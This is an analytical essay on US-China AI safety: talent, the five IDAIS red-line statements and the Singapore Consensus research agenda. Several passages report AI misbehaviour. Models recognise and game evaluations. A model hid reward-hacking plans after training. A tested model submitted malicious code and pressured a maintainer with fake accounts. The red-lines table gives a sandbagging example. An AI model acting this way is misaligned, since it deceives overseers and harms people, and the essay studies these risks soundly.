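In his November essay, Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He defends Anthropic's position with what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company can show that careful practices are possible and pull others towards them. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to superintelligence to set an example induces others to race as well. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. This concession somewhat weakens the case for leading, but it weakens the case for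 joining a careful company much less, since good practice can spread from a company that isn't in front.

Scholars of international relations call the same problem between countries a security dilemma. A step that one country regards as defensive, such as building missile defences in the Cold War, looks like a threat to its rival, and both end up less safe. Beijing's reaction fits this pattern. KPBS reported that the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", while the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology, accuses Anthropic of treating its views on China as articles of faith. The charge seems fair at least for Anthropic's claim that dialogue works best from a large lead, which it makes with little support. The 1972 treaty on missile defences,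 for instance, came after the Soviets had largely caught up in nuclear missiles.

There is also evidence that the West could slow down without first widening its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, so their progress depends partly on having American models to learn from. If American companies held each new model back for another six months of testing, Chinese companies would be learning from models roughly six months older, and the balance might hardly change.

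The estimate is rough because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. It also concerns delays in release, whereas ChinaTalk expects direct limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the US lead substantially, though probably not eliminate it. Even so, the estimate weakens the claim that safety has to wait for a 12-to-24-month lead. The Western version is left with the argument from access, which doesn't depend on the length of the lead.

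### Nearly as capable and widely used

Someone considering China can start with how far its models trail the frontier. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and ChinaTalk cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at only two to three months.

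These figures partly measure different things. Raschka compared overall benchmark scores at one moment, while Epoch's average covers a longer period. All of them are based on publicly available models. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Even a nine-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to train a safety researcher, so Chinese systems will probably pass today's American level long before someone starting a doctorate now finishes it.

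Chinese models also reach many people who never deal with a Chinese company. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight systems are strong at coding, reasoning and working as agents. Trivium China estimates that roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face, meaning versions that other people have adapted for their own purposes, start from a Chinese base model. A weakness in one Chinese base model may therefore turn up in thousands of products elsewhere.

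Open weights make early safety work more important. A company with a closed model can add a filter the day after somebody finds a problem, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it and users can remove its safeguards. The best time to make an open-weight model safe is therefore before release, when the developer chooses what it learns, tests it and decides whether to publish it. Foreign researchers can examine the released model, but they rarely take part in those earlier decisions.

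It is unclear how long this will last. *2028* describes Chinese laboratories as moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered new Chinese export controls on AI and concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. If Chinese companies did close their models, a researcher would have even more reason to work at one of those companies, because nobody outside could study the models properly.

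### The argument from neglect

The main argument for committing to China's ecosystem is that an additional person achieves more where few others are working. The first people to join a safety team fix the obvious faults, and later ones look for subtler problems. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's benefit grows with the logarithm of its size, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Adding one person to a team of 200 increases the benefit by ln(201/200), or about 0.005. Adding one to a team of 10 increases it by ln(11/10), or about 0.095, roughly nineteen times as much.

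Nobody knows the true curve, but Chinese teams are probably much smaller. Qian notes that DeepSeek's total staff was about a twentieth the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025. *2028* reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. An assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests in those areas far less often than American frontier models.

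Concordia AI evaluates the safety of leading models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, though it had since launched a second version of the platform, which makes the two reports harder to compare. The results suggest where an extra researcher is most needed.

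The calculation leaves out how much influence each team has. If managers at the smaller team's company were thirty times less likely to act on the team's findings, the newcomer would do more good on the large team. A team may also be small because its employer doesn't want the work. A Chinese company with five people working on loss of control may have decided that five is already too many, so a sixth might be less valuable than a researcher would expect from the team's size.

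### Safety as compliance

The best recent evidence on what Chinese companies want comes from the World AI Conference held in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, gives two rather different accounts of the conference. In one, Alvin Wang Graylin found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already consider burdensome, and seldom as a research priority of their own. Their plans largely omitted loss of control. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" means security and control of information.

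This explains much of the neglect and makes the gap a less attractive opportunity. A new employee who wanted to study whether models deceive their developers, rather than just prepare models for the compulsory tests, would first have to persuade the company to give the work any computing power. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse, because companies short of chips test less thoroughly. Chinese companies have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because thorough tests of a large model use a lot of computing power.

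Official priorities seem mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

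Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He thinks Xi Jinping's speech there signalled that foreigners should take China's safety community seriously, and he saw a division of labour emerging. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is building tools to test advanced models. Its OpenCompass framework covers hundreds of benchmarks, and because the laboratory trains large models itself, its staff understand their inner workings. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's institute and a Tsinghua institute concentrate on which risks to test for. Zeng's group developed the ForesightSafety Bench tests as part of its work on autonomous agents and on catastrophic, even existential, risks.

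Graylin and Triolo can both be right, because Graylin was describing companies and Triolo was mainly describing research institutes. For a researcher interested in loss of control, the institutes are the obvious place to apply, but they can't make companies cooperate. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has the legal authority to see models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve those models.

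The companies may be changing too. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's use for cyberattacks, and that DeepSeek was working on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. It also reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology. These developments came after Graylin's visit. They strengthen the argument from influence and slightly weaken the argument from neglect, since companies that start to care about safety will hire more people to work on it.

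### The two ecosystems side by side

Money is one of the clearest differences between the Chinese and American ecosystems. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. US government testing also has much less money than US companies. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions a figure of $10 million for CAISI.

China has several testing bodies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a government research academy, has invited companies to register for this year's assessments, which are in addition to the compulsory tests before release.

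| | United States and Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Ahead on general measures | Behind by two to three months according to Asia Society, three according to Raschka (open-weight models only) and about seven on Epoch AI's average |
| Computing power | The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much, by the estimate ChinaTalk uses | Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Anthropic |
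| Safety output | Anthropic considers American laboratories' safety practices well ahead of China's | 3 of 13 leading laboratories had published safety evaluations in 2025, but the number of papers is growing quickly |
| Testing practice | Government institutes and independent groups test models, and Anthropic hosts embedded evaluators | Compulsory tests deal mainly with content; research institutes test for wider risks but seem unable to demand early access |
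| Funding | Far higher company revenue, but only about $10 million for CAISI | Company revenue is about a tenth as large; the state supports the Shanghai AI Laboratory and owns part of DeepSeek |
| Access to models | Companies keep the best models closed, so deep access usually requires a job or an agreement | Anyone can download many of the best models, but only insiders see how developers train them |
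| Pay | High | Roughly an eighth of American levels, according to Qian |

In the table, the West looks better for someone who wants resources, colleagues and a close view of the most advanced systems. China looks better mainly on safety, where it has more work left to do. Pay matters less to someone who wants to reduce risk than to most job-seekers, but it affects who their colleagues would be.

### Who would have influence in China

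The weakest point in the case for committing to China's ecosystem is that an outsider may have little influence there. Someone who arrives from abroad without fluent Chinese or a network among local engineers will struggle to change how a company trains its models, even if few people there work on safety.

This applies much less to Chinese researchers who return from the United States. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned and now hold the kind of post in which people decide how much testing a model gets. But such returns are uncommon. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them still did in 2025. She also reports that Chinese companies find it hard to attract people from the United States because they offer less pay, less computing power and less exciting work.

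That shortage might give a sought-after candidate some bargaining power. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. A well-known researcher with an offer from a Chinese laboratory could similarly insist on a safety team with its own computing budget as a condition of joining. Zvi warns that candidates may praise a practice only to please an employer, which would mislead competitors about how much the practice matters. A condition would be harder to dismiss if the researcher were willing to turn down the offer over it. But Amodei's evidence comes from companies that compete for the same people in the American market, and a newly qualified researcher can't make such demands anywhere.

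The research topic also matters. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to win little support from the Chinese authorities, and thinks proposals to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons have better prospects. A misuse specialist who speaks Chinese and already knows people in the industry therefore has good reason to work at a Chinese developer. Someone who studies how advanced models deceive their overseers will usually learn more at a Western laboratory or government institute. If that researcher is committed to China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Zeng's institute would probably be a better fit than a company.

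## What the five IDAIS statements agree on

In all five IDAIS statements, Chinese and Western scientists say that developers should test or prove the safety of their most capable systems and that somebody else should check the result. They have agreed much less about how dangerous a system has to be before somebody must stop it. The two most recent statements concern AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them (Shanghai, 2025) and people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons (London, 2026).

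### Oxford and the burden of proof

The Oxford signatories called for "coordinated global action" on safety research and governance, but most of their detailed demands were for national laws. In the text CHAI released, they asked governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and adapted versions. Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would examine each frontier developer's information security and the safety of its models.

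A less obvious demand was that developers give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Wrong predictions could show a regulator that a company doesn't understand its own product, for example if it expects its model to refuse dangerous requests and the model then complies.

The signatories also wanted governments to define red lines. Anyone running a system that crossed one would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy, though shutting down every copy of an open-weight model is hardly realistic. Before release, and during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would stay within the lines. Stuart Russell said that companies that couldn't do this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

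The signatories wanted a global network of institutions for AI safety research. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In English, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in Chinese it will. The Chinese version also requires developers to prove their case to get the regulator's approval, which sounds more like a licence than the English wording does. Signatories may therefore describe a slightly stricter agreement when working from the Chinese text.

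### The five red lines from Beijing

The Oxford scientists asked for red lines without naming any. Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed five, and the signatories expected to add more at later meetings. The examples in this table are invented, and the last column contains the wording most likely to cause an argument.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Example of crossing it | Disputable wording |
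|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | An agent rents a server with stolen credentials and installs a working copy of itself there | "Assistance": how much must a person contribute? |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | An agent that handles invoices takes control of the company's bank accounts and locks out the staff | "Unduly" |
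| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | A chatbot helps an untrained person design a nerve agent that they couldn't have designed from textbooks | "Substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An agent told only to make money breaks into a payment company and empties its accounts | "Serious" |
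| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | A model recognises every test of its hacking skill, fails on purpose and passes as harmless | "Consistently" |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do. Read literally, the cyberattack line rules out any system that could carry out a ruinous attack, even if it never attacks anyone. A system crosses the power-seeking line only by acting. This difference matters in practice because engineers can train a model to refuse to hack, but they can hardly remove the ability to hack without also removing the model's skill at finding bugs, which programmers want.

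The replication line is also relevant to work that companies are already doing. Chan reports that American developers are intensely focused on using AI to build better AI, and that Chinese developers are working on it too. Such work stays within the line as long as people approve it and help. Nobody has said whether an engineer gives enough "assistance" by approving an experiment that an AI system designed, ran and analysed.

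To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted each government to register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. National rules would follow a common standard, and companies could enter global markets only if an international audit found that their country's rules met that standard. A Chinese or American company could then lose customers abroad because its own government's rules were too weak. Developers would have to show that their systems wouldn't cross the lines, using rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

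One signatory, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, thought the agreement on the red lines remarkable, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. It went further than what the scientists had agreed on at Oxford. But people who agree that a system must not "unduly" increase its power may have quite different systems in mind.

### How Venice would enforce the lines

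By September 2024, the scientists were working on institutions for AI safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed emergency preparedness agreements, a safety assurance framework and independent research on verification.

Under the emergency agreements, each country would first create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents at home. These authorities would then meet in an international body and commit to registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, which are signs of danger that trigger a response. If a model copied itself onto servers in another country, officials there would already know whom to call and what both sides had promised to do.

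The safety assurance framework would enforce the Beijing red lines. Suppose a company's new model can complete most of the steps needed to copy itself to another computer. The model has passed what the signatories call an early-warning threshold, though it hasn't crossed the red line on replication. A weaker model would need only limited testing, but the developer of this one would have to write a safety case, a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community that their system design is safe". Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if somebody used it in conditions the safety case didn't cover.

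The signatories wanted safety cases because they thought tests alone didn't assess advanced systems in enough detail. Engineers in other safety-critical fields routinely write such cases, but they understand their machines far better than AI developers understand theirs. The Venice signatories themselves wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI didn't yet exist. If regulators applied the framework strictly today, frontier development would probably have to stop until that science existed. Russell would presumably accept a halt, but a company that had just raised billions to train its next model would not.

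A government that limits its own companies wants to know that its rival is doing the same, but the rival doesn't want foreign inspectors reading its trade secrets. The signatories therefore wanted research on verification methods that would let a state confirm specific claims, such as the results of a safety test or the size of a training run, without seeing everything else. They mentioned independent audits, software that records what happened, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for the research through global funds, which would eventually grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI R&D.

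### Deception and control in Shanghai

In July 2025 the scientists addressed deception by AI systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) pointed out that earlier statements had mostly described the risks as future ones. This time the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies.

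The scientists wanted governments to require developers to conduct rigorous safety evaluations, arrange red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), and monitor models before and after release. They wanted the international community to set verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, and an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also asked for investment in systems that are safe by design, so that developers wouldn't have to add safeguards to a finished model.

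The Beijing statement's red line on deception prohibited an ability, whereas the Shanghai proposal concerned actions. Inspectors can observe actions more easily, and a rule about actions leaves developers free to build capable systems. But a model that can tell when people are watching may behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards. Behavioural red lines are therefore least reliable against deception, which was the subject of the meeting.

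### The London forecast

The cyber risk was already real when the scientists met in London in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview on 7 April because of its hacking ability (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). Two days before the meeting began, two British ministers warned business leaders in an open letter that new models were becoming capable of attack work, such as finding weaknesses, that had once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

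The London signatories went further, predicting that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to the English text published by Tsinghua AIR. They wrote that some damage was now likely because preparations had lagged, but that urgent action could still keep it from affecting whole societies.

The year ends in April 2027, and so far the forecast looks plausible. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimated for cybersecurity, ones with similar abilities were due in October or early November 2026. Scoring the forecast will be harder, because the signatories never specified which state-level capabilities they meant. A teenager who used a downloaded model to find an unknown flaw in a browser might count as having one, but an intelligence agency also chooses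 valuable targets and can stay hidden in a network for months.

Their demands on cyberattacks are the most practical in any of the statements. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They would write this into a "legal compact" so that it didn't depend on voluntary promises alone. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to the strongest models to repair flaws before attackers found them, and would check the identity of other users. Governments would protect critical infrastructure, share signs of AI-enabled attacks and pay to modernise old software.

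On biology, the signatories warned that AI systems already outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Studies had shown that the systems gave people substantially more help with virology protocols than the internet alone did. The signatories wanted governments to coordinate internationally on rules requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

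The signatories made different recommendations for closed and open-weight models. Developers of closed models can monitor users and strengthen refusals. For open-weight models, the signatories mainly proposed filtering dangerous biological information out of the training data, so that a user who removes the safeguards finds less to exploit. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so adopting this proposal would require Chinese companies to filter their training data. The signatories admitted that filtering would only slow the spread of dangerous knowledge while researchers looked for something better.

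The focus on non-state actors probably made agreement easier. Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, while Washington and Beijing accuse each other's government agencies of hacking. The London text contains nothing about limiting states' own use of AI in cyberspace.

The English and Chinese versions again differ, and one difference could matter. In English, the scientists recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts", but in Chinese they recommend that states commit to working together on prevention. The United States could therefore follow the English recommendation without working with China. The stakes also differ, probably because of a translation error. The English version refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese version refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

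### The five statements side by side

The signatory counts in the table come from the lists in CHAI's release and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the dialogues' four founders and mentions many others.

| Statement | Risk in focus | Who must act | How anyone would check | Who signed |
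|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Uncontrolled frontier AI, including misuse and loss of control | Governments, through national laws; leading developers, by spending a third of R&D on safety | Registration, independent audits, proof to regulators | 19 people, 4 of them from China |
| Beijing, 2024 | Replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception | Governments, through aligned national rules; developers, who carry the burden of proof | International audits of national rules, with market access at stake | 24 people, 13 of them from China |
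| Venice, 2024 | Catastrophe through loss of control or malicious use | National safety authorities and a new international body; developers, through safety cases | Independent audits, expert approval, monitoring, new verification methods | 31 people, 11 of them from China |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception and escape from human control | Developers, through testing and monitoring; states, through shared red lines | Evaluations, red-teaming, an international body for standards and verification | 32 people, 15 of them from China |
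| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Governments, especially those of the US and China; developers, research institutions and infrastructure operators | Testing by each leading country's own evaluators, with early access to some models | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and others |

The scientists became more precise about remedies and timing. At Oxford, they asked for safety in general and warned about "the coming decades". In London, they told governments to translate old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and warned about the next twelve months.

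Later statements weakened or dropped several of the larger demands. The Oxford and Beijing statements include a target of one third of AI R&D for safety. This became "a significant fraction" in the Venice statement and "sustained investment" in the London one. The one-third target may never have had wide support. At a Concordia AI forum in July 2024, a speaker who also favoured clear red lines suggested devoting 10% of AI R&D to safety. The London statement also leaves out compulsory registration, international audits and the threat of closing markets, and never uses the words "red line" or "existential".

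Some of this follows from the subject, since human extinction is less relevant to a meeting about hackers. The London signatories still mentioned loss of control as one of the later dangers that cyberattacks should warn of. But two rival governments could also adopt their programme more easily, because each would test models with its own people, without outside inspectors. The programme also suits Beijing's interests. Chan says cybersecurity is one of two large-scale AI risks that have received special attention in China, and mentions the many Chinese users who downloaded an AI agent called OpenClaw this year.

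The London and Beijing statements also differ in principle. The Beijing signatories wrote that no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, the London signatories wanted to control who gets such abilities instead of forbidding them, with trusted defenders getting them first and others later, after identity checks. That may well be wiser, since defenders need the same skills as attackers, but nobody seems to have announced the change.

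### Who signed and who is missing

People from Chinese institutions made up about a fifth of the signatories at Oxford, just over half at Beijing, the highest share, and nearly half at Shanghai. People who took part in a dialogue didn't necessarily endorse its statement. According to Tsinghua AIR, more than 20 people took part in the first dialogue and only some of them signed. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but isn't on the list of signatories, although two of his laboratory's researchers are.

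The most serious gap in the signatory lists is among developers. Nobody on the first four lists gives an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Moonshot. The only signatory from Anthropic is Sam Bowman, a researcher who signed at Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, signed at Shanghai while advising Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese companies sent more senior people. The chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed at Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed at Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun signed at Shanghai.

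Even a chief executive's signature on such a text doesn't bind the company. Most of the people who could set aside a third of an R&D budget, or hold back a model for six months, never put their names to the idea. Developers do join less political exercises. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include employees of Microsoft and Ant Group, as well as those of the companies already mentioned.

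Formal promises have not closed the gap either. Companies from several countries, including China, made safety commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found compliance patchy worldwide and reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. DeepSeek was also missing from the updated Chinese industry commitments of July 2025. The IDAIS statements are good evidence of what a group of senior scientists want companies to do, but not of what the companies will accept.

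### Whether AI has crossed the deception line

In the Beijing statement, a system crosses the deception line if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing one of the other four lines, so a chatbot doesn't cross it merely by lying about having read a document.

Some of the ingredients are present in 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the expert review of the same name, reports that models have learned to distinguish safety evaluations from real use, which makes the evaluations less trustworthy. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models also cheat often enough that researchers have built a new benchmark to measure it. A model that cheats on a coding task has misled somebody about its work, but not necessarily about whether it would build a weapon or copy itself.

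An incident in Britain comes closer. In July 2026, while the AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), adds that when researchers separately asked the model about such attacks, it often said they would be harmful. Anyone who relied on those answers would have misjudged how likely it was to attack. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong notes that the tests caused no known harm but takes them as a sign of how hard capable systems are to control.

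The incident still falls short of the red line. The institute found out what the model had done, so the model didn't deceive its testers consistently. Muddled training, as well as concealment, can make a model say one thing and do another. When the institute repeated the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often said openly that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising tests.

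There is no public proof that any system has crossed the deception line. Such proof would be hard to get because researchers can report only the deceptions they catch. A system that fully met the Beijing description would look safe to everybody responsible for it. Testers can partly overcome this problem by examining a model's internal workings, or by giving it tests that it can't tell from ordinary work. More testers would also help, since a model that fools one team may not fool another. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models.

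Regulators would do better to treat a model's ability to recognise tests as one of the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. Current systems have passed that threshold, so under the Venice framework their developers would owe the authorities a safety case.

The red line on cyberattacks has held up less well. The London signatories wrote that some frontier systems can carry out operations that once took specialists weeks, and can exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Fattahi adds that AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. If the Beijing line forbids the ability to do serious damage, Mythos Preview seems to have crossed it, unless "autonomously" excludes a model that needs a person to choose the target. The Oxford proposal called for shutting down every copy of a model that crossed a red line. Anthropic instead gave selected institutions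 access, then released the model more widely after adding safeguards, much as the London signatories would soon recommend.

### Red lines without numbers

Critics can fairly complain that the Beijing lines are unenforceable as written. A regulator would need to know what counts as a "serious" loss, how much extra help with a weapon is "substantial", and how many successful deceptions make a "consistent" deceiver. The technology news site Futurism made a related complaint about the Venice statement, finding its remedies detailed but the exact risks "relatively vague".

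At Venice, the scientists acknowledged that the world still needed more scientific consensus on risks and red lines. According to the ITU, in 2025 Ya-Qin Zhang, who had signed the Beijing statement, called for investment in research to define red lines, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI proposed an international effort to define them.

Their best reply is that numerical thresholds were always meant to come later. The Beijing signatories asked researchers to turn the red lines into practical tests before any system was likely to cross them. A threshold based on the benchmarks of March 2024 would have gone out of date quickly. General wording also let people sign who would have argued over a percentage.

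In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published some of the thresholds in a risk framework. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. An accompanying technical report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against them. This shows that researchers can make most of the Beijing list measurable. But American regulators have no obligation to accept thresholds chosen by one laboratory and one partner. The laboratory also builds large models itself, and Concordia's Tse had just signed the Shanghai statement.

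More detailed red lines may also get less agreement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes discussions in Athens that produced ideas for red lines in seven areas, including loss of control, children's safety, autonomous weapons and human rights. The specific lines had notable support but not full consensus. The Athens list was broader than Beijing's, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the five Beijing lines drew signatures partly because they were short and general.

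Dong argues for safety that outsiders can verify, but also recognises that where to draw a red line remains a political choice. Scientists can measure how much a model improves a novice's chances of making a pathogen, but whether a 20% improvement is too much depends on how much a society values open models and medical research. Measurement is the more promising subject for joint research. A trial that tested Chinese and American models with similar groups of novices would give both governments the same figures, even if they then drew the line in different places.

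## The Singapore Consensus as a shared research agenda

The Singapore Consensus lists research questions that scientists can agree need answering even if they disagree about where red lines belong. It leaves out policy and covers only technical research that would make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The first edition appeared in May 2025 and the second in July 2026.

### How the document is made

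A committee of eight wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) in 2025. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin came from Tsinghua. The others were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Tegan Maharaj of the Montreal institute Mila and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to the paper, the draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and on earlier lists of research priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute. Everyone at the April conference then received the draft, and more than 100 participants could comment in writing and in person. The committee revised the text several times and published it twelve days after the conference.

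All the lists the committee used came from British or American organisations. Chinese participants were therefore commenting on an agenda whose outline came largely from the West, although two of its eight drafters worked in Beijing.

All eight returned in 2026 on a committee of fourteen. The newcomers included Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Five of the fourteen members now came from Chinese institutions. Three lead writers, one from Concordia AI, updated the text. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the same rounds of comment and revision as before. Participants came from 13 countries, up from 11.

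Both editions build on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The British government commissioned that report and the British institute provides its secretariat, according to a press release in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, *2026 年《國際人工智能安全報告》勾勒快速變革與新興風險* (2026). The report reviews what researchers know, while the Consensus proposes what they should study next. For example, Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores can't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, so the Consensus contributors want benchmarks closer to real use.

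The two texts also share people, including Bengio and the lead writer Sören Mindermann, so agreement between them is weak confirmation of either.

### What the contributors agreed to

Being listed as a contributor means that a person took part and had the chance to comment. The published procedure includes no vote or approval of individual items, and the writers didn't record who objected to what. At an IDAIS meeting, a participant who dislikes the statement can decline to sign it. In Singapore, a contributor who thought a section worthless could be listed on a paper that kept it, if the writers judged that most colleagues disagreed with the objection.

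Contributors to the Singapore Consensus speak only for themselves, as Song and colleagues note, so an OpenAI researcher's participation doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. Participants don't have to fund or do the research.

The organisers also wanted agreement. According to SCAI's conference page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on which research matters. It is good evidence that researchers from rival countries and companies could accept the list as a whole, but much weaker evidence that most of them care about any particular item.

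Still, people can agree on what to research without agreeing on how serious the danger is. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control implausible in the next several years and others consider it likely. Both groups can support better ways to measure the risk, since each expects the measurements to support its view. This may be why a list of research questions can attract contributors who would not sign a statement about human extinction.

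### The three areas of 2025

The first edition divides safety research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems and control after release.

In risk assessment, researchers try to estimate how severe and how likely a possible harm is. They still lack a reliable way to find abilities that a model reveals only under unusual conditions. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. Testers can't try every code and language, so finding no dangerous abilities doesn't prove that a model has none. The contributors want efficient ways to infer that hidden abilities exist. They also want more careful measurement in general, because a benchmark may capture a model's skill at taking tests more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

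Development follows the steps of ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers specify how they want a system to behave, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. Even writing the specification is hard. In one documented case, a model found weaknesses in the way its developer scored its programming, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the intended problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. The research problem is to find loopholes in a specification before a model does. One suggestion is to red-team the specification itself, as testers already do with finished models.

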